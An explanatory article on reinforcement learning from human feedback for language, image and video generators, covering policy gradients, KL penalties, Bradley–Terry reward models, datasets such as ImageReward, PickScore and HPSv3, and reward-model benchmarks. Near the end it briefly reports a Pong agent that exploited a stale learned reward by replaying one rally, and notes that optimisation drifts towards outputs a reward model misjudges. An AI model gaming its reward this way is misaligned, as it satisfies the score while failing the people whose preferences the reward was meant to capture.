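# Reinforcement learning from human preference rewards in language models and diffusion models

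## What are generative models trained to do, and what can reinforcement learning add?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare pairs of outputs and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to give outputs numerical scores that predict these choices. Further training then makes the original model more likely to produce high-scoring outputs. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, then on language models, and, from about 2023, on diffusion models that generate images and video. Language and image models can already produce fluent text or plausible pictures after pretraining on very large collections of them, and human feedback is meant to supply what that pretraining leaves out.

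### Language models

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. To write a response, a program draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. Pretraining adjusts $\theta$ to raise the log-probability of each actual next token in the training text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) presented GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model trained this way.

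Language models are trained to predict text as it occurs on the web. There, a question may be followed by its answer, by more questions (in an exam paper) or by a confident mistake (on a forum), and an accurate predictor must give each continuation the right probability. Likewise, if harmful requests in the training text are usually followed by instructions for carrying them out, the correct prediction is to comply. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) contrasted next-token prediction with the objective "follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely", and argued that making models larger does not by itself close the gap. Lack of ability does not fully explain the gap either. They found that GPT-3 could summarise computer code or answer questions about it if prompted carefully enough, but usually did not when simply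 instructed to.

The most direct remedy is to give the model better text to imitate. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had about 40 contractors write demonstrations of the desired behaviour for prompts that came partly from OpenAI's customers and partly from the contractors themselves. The dataset had about 13,000 training prompts. Supervised fine-tuning continues training the pretrained model on such demonstrations, with the same next-token loss as in pretraining.

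This helps, but it is still imitation. A demonstration shows one acceptable answer but not how much worse the alternatives are. The loss also scores errors token by token, regardless of their consequences, so leaving out a "not" counts as one wrong token even though it reverses the meaning of the sentence. And because the training text comes from people, the loss never evaluates the model's own writing.

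### Diffusion models

Most image generators do not build a picture piece by piece. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. The version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, developed begins with a fixed forward process that destroys a training image $x_0$ by degrees:

$$q(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = \mathcal{N}\big(x_t;\ \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1},\ \beta_t I\big)$$

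The symbol $\mathcal{N}$ denotes a normal, or Gaussian, distribution, with its mean given first and its variance second. Each step shrinks the image slightly and adds a little noise. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with $\beta_t$ rising from 0.0001 to 0.02, after which almost nothing of the picture remains. The steps combine into a single formula, so that training can jump straight to any noise level:

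$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \bar\alpha_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-\beta_s)$$

Learning enters only in the reverse direction. As long as the forward steps are small, a Gaussian is also adequate for undoing them:

$$p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) = \mathcal{N}\big(x_{t-1};\ \mu_\theta(x_t, t),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

The variance $\sigma_t^2$ is a constant set in advance for each step, and the network supplies the mean. It does so indirectly, by estimating the noise in $x_t$. Write that estimate as $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$; the mean is then

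$$\mu_\theta(x_t,t) = \frac{x_t}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}} - \frac{\beta_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{(1-\beta_t)(1-\bar\alpha_t)}}$$

Training repeatedly takes an image, picks a random step $t$, mixes in a known amount of noise, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$.

The sampler generates pictures from the trained network. It starts with pure noise $x_T$ and repeatedly computes the mean for the next state and adds fresh noise of variance $\sigma_t^2$, until the last step produces $x_0$ without added noise. The sequence from $x_T$ to $x_0$ is the denoising trajectory. The probability of any one step is easy to compute because the step is a Gaussian, but the probability of the finished picture is hard to compute because a great many trajectories could have led to it. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner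 and colleagues, 2023) bases its method on this difference.

To make the picture depend on a prompt, a text encoder converts the caption into a set of vectors $c$, which the network receives at every step. Most samplers also strengthen the caption's influence through classifier-free guidance, a technique from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they replaced the condition at random, with a set probability, by an empty one, so that a single network learned to denoise both with and without it. At sampling time the two estimates combine:

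$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)$$

With $w=0$ this is ordinary conditional sampling. A larger $w$ moves the estimate further in the direction the caption already moved it. Some accounts, including *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), write the same rule with a guidance scale $s = 1+w$. As guidance increases, individual images improve and fit their condition better, but they become more alike. Guidance can only amplify the association between captions and pictures that the network has already learned. If the network learned "to the left of" poorly from its training data, a higher $w$ won't correct that.

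### Flow matching

Many recent image generators use a close relative of diffusion. Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*, trained a network to output a velocity $v_\theta(x,t)$, meaning the direction and speed at which a point $x$ should move at time $t$ on its way between noise and data. In the simplest version, the rectified flow of Liu and Gong (2022), in *Flow Straight and Fast*, each training example lies on a straight line between an image and a noise sample:

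$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t) - (\epsilon - x_0)\big\|^2$$

Time here runs from data at $t=0$ to noise at $t=1$, while Lipman and colleagues use the reverse direction. Many such lines pass near any given point, each with its own velocity, and the squared error is smallest when the network outputs their average velocity. Lipman and colleagues proved that this average field carries the whole noise distribution to the data distribution. They also proved that training on individual lines gives the same gradient as training on the average, which could not be computed directly. The learned paths may curve even though the training lines are straight.

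Generation means solving the ordinary differential equation $dx_t/dt = v_\theta(x_t,t)$ backwards from noise, in small steps of size $\Delta$:

$$x_{t-\Delta} = x_t - \Delta\, v_\theta(x_t,t)$$

In a rectified flow, all the randomness is in the starting noise. The path from there is fixed, so no step has a range of alternatives with probabilities, which is inconvenient for reinforcement learning. Rectified flows are attractive because a straighter path needs fewer evaluations of the network, which makes generation faster. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, compared 61 training formulations before building Stable Diffusion 3. Plain rectified flow had an average rank of 5.67, behind an established diffusion recipe at 2.88, but a variant that spent more of its training on intermediate noise levels came first, at 1.54.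 Stable Diffusion 3 and the Flux models are rectified flows, although papers such as *ConceptAttention* (2025) call them diffusion models for convenience.

### Why matching captioned images is not enough

Diffusion and flow matching both train a model to reproduce the distribution of images that go with a given caption. Whether an image fits a user's prompt therefore depends first on the training captions. Esser and colleagues observe that human-written captions tend to focus on the main subject and omit the background, composition and any visible text. They trained two otherwise identical models, one on original captions and one on an even mix of original and machine-written captions, and tested both on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether the objects, colours, counts and positions in a prompt appear in the image. The mix raised the overall success rate from 43.3% to 49.8%, and the rate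 on prompts about relative position from 6.5% to 18%. Larger models also did better. Among their later models tested at the same resolution, the position score was 0.16 for the smallest and 0.40 for the largest.

Better captions and bigger networks can therefore correct some faults, so not every bad image is evidence for reinforcement learning. Other faults look harder to remove this way. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *ImageReward* that the pretraining data is noisy and differs from the prompts that users type. The recurring faults they list include wrong numbers of objects, distorted limbs, unappealing styles and harmful content. A model that learns its data faithfully will also reproduce the ugly and violent parts.

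The choice of training objective also affects image quality. Ho and colleagues trained one model on the proper bound on the likelihood of the data and another on the simplified squared error given above, which drops the bound's weights. The first had a slightly better likelihood bound (3.70 bits per dimension against 3.75), but its images were far worse by FID, a measure of the statistical distance between generated and real images, on which lower is better (13.51 against 3.17). FID may in turn be a poor guide to human judgement. When Xu and colleagues ranked six text-to-image models by both, the rank correlation was 0.09. That figure is only suggestive, because there were few models, the researchers themselves were the judges, and the two rankings used different prompts. But there is good reason to expect a weak link, because FID compares whole collections of images and doesn't measure whether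 each picture suits its prompt.

### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning trains a model to increase a numerical reward rather than to copy examples. The policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ assigns a probability to each action $a$ in a state $s$. When the policy is a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. For a diffusion model, each denoising step can serve as an action. A trajectory $\tau$ is the full sequence of states and actions, which for a language model is one complete response. In RLHF, the model usually receives the reward $r(\tau)$ once, at the end of the trajectory. The aim is to maximise the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}[r(\tau)]$.

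The obstacle is that a reward may come from a person or a separate program, with no derivative to follow. The score-function policy gradient, also called REINFORCE after an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, avoids the need for one:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\, r(\tau)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

It follows from the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change in the parameters that would make the sampled action more probable, and the reward scales that change. Training therefore consists of sampling from the model and raising the log-probability of each sample in proportion to its reward. If every reward were 1 and the samples came from human writers instead of the model, this would be supervised fine-tuning.

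Raw rewards make the gradient estimate noisy. Suppose a model samples two responses to one prompt, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.7. Both updates make their response more likely, and only the small difference between the rewards shows which response is better. Subtracting the expected reward, say 0.8, gives each response's advantage, here +0.1 and −0.1, so the better response becomes more likely and the worse one less likely. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and a well-chosen baseline reduces the variance of the estimate.

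Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning trains the model on its own outputs, including failures, and can use anything that yields a score as a goal. Black and colleagues give the example of file size, which prompts cannot control because captions rarely mention it. An alternative that takes less compute is to generate many outputs and keep the best. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, object that this works only if the model is already likely enough to produce good outputs, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model to produce them more often. That is true, but reinforcement learning has a similar limitation. A policy gradient also learns only from the outputs the policy samples, and if every attempt at a hard prompt fails equally, all the advantages are zero.

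A policy that chases a score can also drift far from the fluent model it started as. The standard measure of that drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, measured against a fair one, it is about 0.37 (in natural-logarithm units); with the roles exchanged it is about 0.51. For two denoising steps with the same fixed variance it reduces to $\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2/2\sigma_t^2$, the squared distance between their means on a scale set by the noise. RLHF usually subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward, with the frozen starting model, known as the reference model, as $q$. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of Diffusion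 Models*, write the resulting objective, for language and diffusion models alike, as

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

where $\beta$ now sets the strength of the penalty and has nothing to do with the noise schedule.

Developers start with a pretrained generator, often one that has also had supervised fine-tuning, and have it produce several outputs for each of many prompts. People compare the outputs and mark which they prefer. A reward model learns to predict those preferences, so it can score far more outputs than people could review. The generator then produces outputs for new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a policy-gradient algorithm such as PPO raises the probability of those that scored better than expected, while the KL penalty limits how far the generator drifts. Developers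 can then collect new comparisons of the improved generator's outputs and repeat the process, though Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from models that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. People's judgements reach the generator only through the reward model, so the results depend heavily on how well a single score can represent those judgements.

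## How are human comparisons turned into a reward function?

Researchers had learned rewards from people's rankings in small problems for some years before Christiano, Leike and colleagues made the idea work with large neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained simulated robots and Atari players that had no access to the true score. Three processes ran at once. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent's behaviour and marked which they preferred. A neural network was fitted to all the choices collected so far and used to predict reward. The agent kept acting and updated its policy to earn more of that predicted reward.

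The tests covered eight simulated robotics tasks, with 700 human comparisons each, and seven Atari games, with 5,500 each. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then took three to five seconds per comparison, for a total of 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time. They saw less than 1% of what the agent did. On the robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were nearly enough to match ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed. The agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. On the racing game Enduro, it beat the standard algorithm trained on the true score, because people gave credit for any progress towards passing another car, whereas random exploration rarely earns the points for passing one. Each result with real human feedback comes from a single run, so the differences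 between games are weak evidence.

The method is most useful where nobody can write down a reward. The researchers made 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour, and from these a one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright. They estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, so human feedback no longer cost far more than the rest of the training.

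### Why comparisons and not scores

Christiano and colleagues found that people gave much more consistent comparisons than absolute scores, especially on the robotics tasks. Unlike a comparison, a mark out of ten depends on a private scale, which differs between judges and may drift over an afternoon.

A second reason to use comparisons instead of scores would hold even if people were perfectly consistent. The researchers replaced the human judges with a program that knew the exact total reward of each clip. They then trained one network to predict these totals and another to predict which of two clips had the higher total. On the robotics tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that predicting them was a hard regression problem. On the Atari games, where the rewards had been reduced to little more than their sign, neither approach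 was consistently better.

A single comparison does not show whether the preferred output was slightly better or far better. A statistical model can recover some of this information from many comparisons, because people choose a slightly better output only somewhat more often than the alternative.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

Nearly all reward models rest on an assumption that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired contests. Give each output a positive strength $s$, and suppose that the first output wins with probability $s_1/(s_1+s_2)$. To let scores take any value, including negative ones, write each strength as $s = e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score. Then divide top and bottom by $e^{r_1}$:

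$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ without a subscript is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Chess ratings work the same way, in that the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. For clips of behaviour, $r$ is the sum of the predicted rewards over the clip.

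Training then chooses the network's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the output that the person preferred and $y_l$ for the other, this means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose a reward model gives two answers scores of 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$. The loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$ if the person chooses the first answer and $-\log 0.31 = 1.17$ if they choose the second. The gradient with respect to the score difference has size 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so a choice that contradicts the model's prediction has more than twice the effect on the scores of one that confirms it.

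Only the difference enters the formula. Add 5 to both scores, giving 6.2 and 5.4, and the difference is still 0.8, the probability is still 0.69, and the loss is unchanged. The same holds for any constant, and the constant can vary from prompt to prompt:

$$\big(r(x,y_w)+c(x)\big)-\big(r(x,y_l)+c(x)\big) = r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$$

The comparisons therefore leave the zero point undetermined, so a score of 3 for a poem and 2 for an answer to a tax question does not mean that the poem is the better response. This does little harm in reinforcement learning if the algorithm subtracts the expected reward for each prompt, because the constant then cancels. The comparisons do fix the scale, because a given gap in score corresponds to a given degree of consistency in people's choices. Doubling both scores in the earlier example raises the difference to 1.6 and the predicted probability to 0.83.

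The model also makes the strong assumption that differences in score add up across comparisons. If people prefer A to B 69% of the time and B to C 69% of the time, then under the model they must prefer A to C 83% of the time. Real choices may not follow this pattern. The formula does not distinguish one person who wavers from two groups who firmly disagree, which bears on whether human judgements are a sound basis for alignment.

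Researchers usually adjust the basic loss to handle messy data. Christiano and colleagues let people declare a tie, which counted as half a vote for each clip, and discarded pairs that people could not compare. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This keeps the predicted probability of either choice at 5% or more, so the loss on a single choice cannot exceed about 3. Otherwise, one careless click on a pair with very different scores could produce an enormous loss.

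### Reward models for text

A reward model for text is usually a modified language model. Ouyang and colleagues started with a GPT-3 model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. They replaced its last layer, which produces token probabilities, with a scalar head, which outputs a single number for a prompt and its complete response. The network already represents a great deal about language, so training on the comparisons only has to shape how it scores responses. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, because a larger one needed far more computing power and its training could be unstable.

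A labeller has to read the prompt carefully before judging any response, so ranking several responses at once yields more comparisons per reading of the prompt than judging two. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine responses for each of about 33,000 training prompts. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so nine responses give 36. If a labeller ranks four responses in the order B, A, D, C, the six pairs are: B over A, B over D, B over C, A over D, A over C and D over C.

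These pairs are not independent, since each response appears in $K-1$ of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They solved the problem by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{(w,l)}\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

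This also takes less compute, because the network processes each of the nine responses once instead of running separately for each of the 36 pairs. Before reinforcement learning, they shifted all the scores by a constant so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. They could do this because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss.

The instructions to labellers matter as much as the mathematics, because a reward model learns whichever priority labellers applied when making the comparisons. While collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user, even where a request might be harmful. In the final evaluations, they asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The labellers also had to guess each customer's intent from the prompt alone.

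Labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In a separate test, the researchers split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the new group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for labellers whose choices had been in the training data. A reward model can be more accurate than the rate at which two labellers agree. If 84% of labellers would choose the more popular response in every pair, two of them would agree about 73% of the time ($0.84^2 + 0.16^2$), but a model that always picked the popular response would be right 84% of the time. If instead labellers were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the best possible accuracy would equal the agreement rate. The highest possible accuracy was therefore between about 73% and 84%, depending on how the disagreement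 was spread across pairs.

Researchers outside the large companies mostly rely on open preference datasets. In 2022, Anthropic released about 170,000 human comparisons of chatbot responses, in separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness. UltraFeedback (2023) has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, graded by GPT-4 rather than by people. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) has more than 40,000 comparisons made by human annotators. The largest, SynPref-40M (2025), has 40 million pairs. To curate it, a team at Skywork had people verify some of the labels and used language models to predict the rest from those.

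### Reward models for images

An image reward model has to judge both whether an image fits the prompt and whether it looks good. Researchers built the first ones by adapting networks already trained to relate images to text. CLIP, the best known, has one encoder for images and another for text, each of which outputs a vector. The more closely the two vectors point in the same direction, the better the match. BLIP is a similar network in which the image and text features can also interact before the output.

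Xu and colleagues built ImageReward on BLIP. Annotators from a professional labelling company first rated images for fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, and then ranked four to nine images for each prompt. In two months they produced 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts, which real users had written for Stable Diffusion. The reward model overfitted quickly, so the researchers froze some of its layers. It predicted 65.1% of held-out choices, close to the 65.3% rate at which annotators agreed with each other, while plain CLIP predicted 54.8%. Increasing the training prompts from 1,000 to 8,000 raised accuracy by only two points.

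ImageReward's agreement with human judgements varies widely around the average, depending on the prompt. *DPOK* (2023), a paper on fine-tuning image generators, found that on simple prompts ImageReward agreed with people on 86% of pairs when the prompt tested colour and 74% when it tested the number of objects. On complex prompts from real users, it agreed on 65%. Training on this reward should therefore give a clearer signal about colour than about counting.

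Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, took a different approach to finding judges. They put a free image generator on the web. Users typed a prompt, received two images and picked the better one or declared a tie, after which a new image replaced the loser. The people judging were thus the people who had wanted the picture. This gave 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users. The researchers fine-tuned a large version of CLIP on them in under an hour and called the result PickScore:

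$$r(x,y) = T\; E_{\text{text}}(x)\cdot E_{\text{image}}(y)$$

Here $E_{\text{text}}$ and $E_{\text{image}}$ are the two encoders and $T$ is a learned scaling factor.

PickScore reached 70.5% accuracy on a test set of 500 examples, while human experts reached 68.0%. Kirstain and colleagues called this superhuman performance, but the experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues, and they had to guess what a stranger had in mind when typing the prompt. Predictions earned half a point when either the user or the predictor declared a tie, so random guessing scored 56.8% and the results cannot be compared with ordinary pairwise accuracy. The researchers also noticed that PickScore often scored the prettier image above the one that followed the prompt.

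Data from volunteers on the web also has gaps and repetitions. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Human Preference Score v2* that 35% of Pick-a-Pic's examples use a prompt that occurs more than 50 times. For their own dataset, HPDv2, 57 paid contractors made 798,090 choices between images, which included real photographs and the output of nine generators. They also had ChatGPT rewrite many of the prompts. About 15% of the prompts in the database they drew on named the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski. Users had found that adding his name improved Stable Diffusion's output, but it doesn't help with a generator that wasn't trained on his work.

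HPSv2, a CLIP model fine-tuned on the HPDv2 dataset, reached 83.3% accuracy on that dataset's test set. A single person agreed with the averaged ranking of ten people 85.0% of the time, and with one other person 78.1% of the time. The model's score is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose its training settings to maximise accuracy on the same test set.

HPSv2's lead over ImageReward is much smaller than 83% against 65% suggests, because those accuracies come from test sets of different difficulty. On ImageReward's test set, HPSv2 scored only 65.7%. All the images in that set came from Stable Diffusion, whereas HPDv2 compares strong generators with weak ones. HPDv2's annotators agreed 93% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the older GLIDE, but only 62% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with CogView2, which was closer in quality.

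### Vision-language models as judges

By 2025 most developers of image rewards had moved from CLIP to vision-language models (VLMs), which are language models that also take images as input. As with text rewards, they usually replace the layer that outputs words with one that outputs a number. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen2-VL, a VLM with 7 billion parameters. Its dataset, HPDv3, has 1.17 million comparisons over 1.08 million images. It adds images from newer generators such as Flux, choices by users of the commercial service Midjourney, and high-quality photographs as examples of very good images. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair outside the Midjourney data, and only pairs with more than 95% confidence among annotators went into training.

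HPSv3 outputs a mean score and a measure of uncertainty for each image. The predicted preference is the Bradley–Terry probability averaged over the possible scores. In the earlier example, with mean scores of 1.2 and 0.4, giving each score a standard deviation of 1 lowers the probability of preferring the first image from 0.69 to about 0.64. The network can therefore predict a less certain preference in a hard case without scoring the two images as equally good.

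On the HPDv3 test set, HPSv3 scored 76.9%, against 65.3% for HPSv2 and 58.6% for ImageReward. Ma and colleagues trained variants to find the source of the gain. The new loss contributed little, since the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss gave 76.3%. The size of the backbone, the pretrained network underneath, mattered much more. A 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL reached 66.3%, compared with 63.5% for CLIP trained on the same data, but it did worse than CLIP on the three other test sets. So the gain seems to come from using a large and capable VLM, and not just from replacing CLIP with any VLM.

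A VLM can also write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, but this has not clearly improved accuracy. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), UnifiedReward, a general reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision, averaged 72.8% over four image test sets, while the version that reasons first averaged 69.6%.

### Scoring noisy images

VLM rewards take a lot of compute to use in training. Stable Diffusion and most of its successors denoise a compressed representation called a latent, which a separate decoder converts into pixels at the end. A VLM needs the finished picture, so every score requires decoding the latent and then running a network with billions of parameters.

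Liu and colleagues avoided the decoding by building a reward model, DiNa-LRM, from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator with about 2 billion parameters. They collected features from several of its layers and trained a small additional network to convert them into a score. Because the generator had only processed noisy latents, they added noise to both images in each training pair, at a random level $t$ between 0 and 1, and kept the human label.

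The label becomes less reliable as a guide when noise hides the features that people judged. To allow for this, they used an older alternative to Bradley–Terry that the psychologist Louis Thurstone devised, in which each judgement is a true score plus Gaussian error:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{2\,(2t^2+0.01)}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one. This form is for a rectified flow, where the noise has standard deviation $t$. A score difference of 0.1 means a 76% chance of preferring the first image when there is no noise, but only 55% at $t=0.4$. The full method, trained at all noise levels, averaged 71.5% accuracy over the four test sets, compared with 64.9% for a version trained only on clean images. Accuracy was highest when the researchers added a moderate amount of noise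 to an image before scoring it, which is how they normally used the model. Averaging over several noise levels raised accuracy to 72.5%.

The table compares the five main image rewards. The last column gives Liu and colleagues' results on GenAI-Bench, a collection of human votes that none of them was trained on.

| Reward model | Backbone | Training comparisons | Accuracy on its own test set | Accuracy on GenAI-Bench |
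|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (2023) | BLIP | about 137,000, including test pairs | 65.1% | 63.4% |
| PickScore (2023) | CLIP-H | 583,747 | 70.5%, with half points for ties | 70.0% |
| HPSv2 (2023) | CLIP-H | 645,090 | 83.3% | 67.6% |
| HPSv3 (2025) | Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 1.17 million | 76.9% | 71.0% |
| DiNa-LRM (2026) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | about 800,000 | 75.0% | 68.4% |

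On this neutral test, HPSv3 scores only one point higher than PickScore, which is two years older and uses a much smaller network. On the HPDv3 test set, HPSv3 leads by more than ten points. Part of that larger lead must come from training on data from the same source as the test set.

### Video

A reward model for video must also assess motion, because a clip can look excellent frame by frame while its subject moves impossibly. Developers have therefore tended to score each quality separately. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025), the paper behind the VideoAlign project, introduced a dataset of 182,000 human annotations covering visual quality, motion quality and fit to the prompt. Its reward model, VideoReward, is a VLM that gives each of these a numerical score and is trained with a loss that accounts for ties.

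A commercial system may train several reward models. *Seedance 1.0* (2025) describes three for its video generator. A vision-language model scores fit to the prompt and structural stability. A second model scores motion, to make it vivid and free of artefacts. The third scores aesthetics from selected still frames, on the grounds that a video's beauty depends mainly on those. Separate scores let developers see which quality is lagging, but they still have to decide how to weigh motion against beauty, because the preference data no longer determines that.

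Good video annotations are still scarce. *Aligning Human Sense* (2026) trained its reward models on Video-Bench, which has only 8,799 videos, though annotators assessed them on nine dimensions. HPDv3 has more than a hundred times as many images.

### How reward models are tested

The simplest test is the one used so far, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred output gets the higher score. Its two weaknesses are that the test pairs usually come from the same generators and annotators as the training pairs, and that random guessing scores 50%.

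For text, *RewardBench 2* by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) is a harder standard test, on which models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench. Most of its items have one good response and three bad ones, and the reward model passes only if it gives the good response the highest score. Guessing succeeds on 25% of these items. A model that is right on 90% of pairs would pass only about 73% of them if its errors were independent. The items cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. Another set contains questions with several equally correct answers, which a good reward model should score similarly.

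The nearest equivalent for images is *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2025), which has 1,000 expert-labelled pairs for each of four tasks, including text-to-image generation and image editing. VideoAlign came with a video benchmark, VideoGen-RewardBench. But most papers on image rewards still report accuracy on the test sets of ImageReward, HPDv2 and HPDv3.

Rewards can also be evaluated by how well they rank whole generators instead of single images. Ma and colleagues compared the rankings from several rewards with human rankings and found a correlation of 0.94 for HPSv3, 0.87 for HPSv2 and 0.30 for CLIP. These numbers look much better than the pairwise accuracies because errors on individual images average out. A high correlation is therefore more reassuring when choosing between generators than when training one, since reinforcement learning depends on differences between outputs for the same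 prompt.

### Does a more accurate reward model train better?

Reward models trained on human comparisons seem to help in choosing the best of several finished outputs. Kirstain and colleagues generated many images per prompt and used different scores to select the best one. People preferred the image selected with PickScore over the one selected with plain CLIP 71% of the time. Ma and colleagues used reward models to choose first among four generators and then among successive refinements of an image. In a test with 100 images, people preferred the results obtained with HPSv3 over those obtained with ImageReward 87% of the time.

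Training a policy uses the size of the differences between reward scores as well as their order. Suppose two reward models rank four responses identically, one with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the other with 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. They are equally accurate, but the second gives advantages a hundred times smaller. Multiplying its scores by 100 would fix this, but rescaling would not help if a reward model separates outputs that the policy never produces and gives nearly equal scores to the ones it does. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow for this reason, and that a less accurate one can do better if it gives the policy's own outputs more widely spread scores. The best reward model for one policy may therefore not be the best for another.

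Malik and colleagues found that reward models with high scores on their benchmark also tended to be better at picking the best of many responses. A high score was not enough to ensure good results in PPO training, where results were worse if the reward model and the policy came from different base models.

Liu and colleagues found a similar result for images. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 150 steps with ReFL, a method that passes the reward's gradient directly into the generator, using either HPSv3 or their own less accurate DiNa-LRM. The reward being optimised rose faster with DiNa-LRM than with HPSv3, as did PickScore, which was not used in training. Peak memory use was about half as high. These results are suggestive but far from conclusive, because DiNa-LRM shared a backbone with the generator, the same training settings may have suited one reward better than the other,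 and the independent evaluation used a reward model rather than human raters.

Christiano and colleagues saw a version of the same effect in 2017. Their robots, trained on a reward learned from 1,400 comparisons, did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. A program made these comparisons by always choosing the clip with the higher true reward. The researchers suspected that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success.

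A reward model can fit its data and still fail. In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", when all the comparisons were collected at the start of training, the reward model's data included no behaviour from more skilled agents. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any, and played the same rally over and over. Collecting new comparisons throughout training prevented this. Accuracy on a fixed test set does not measure how a reward model will score outputs unlike those in its data, and optimising a policy tends to move it towards such outputs.

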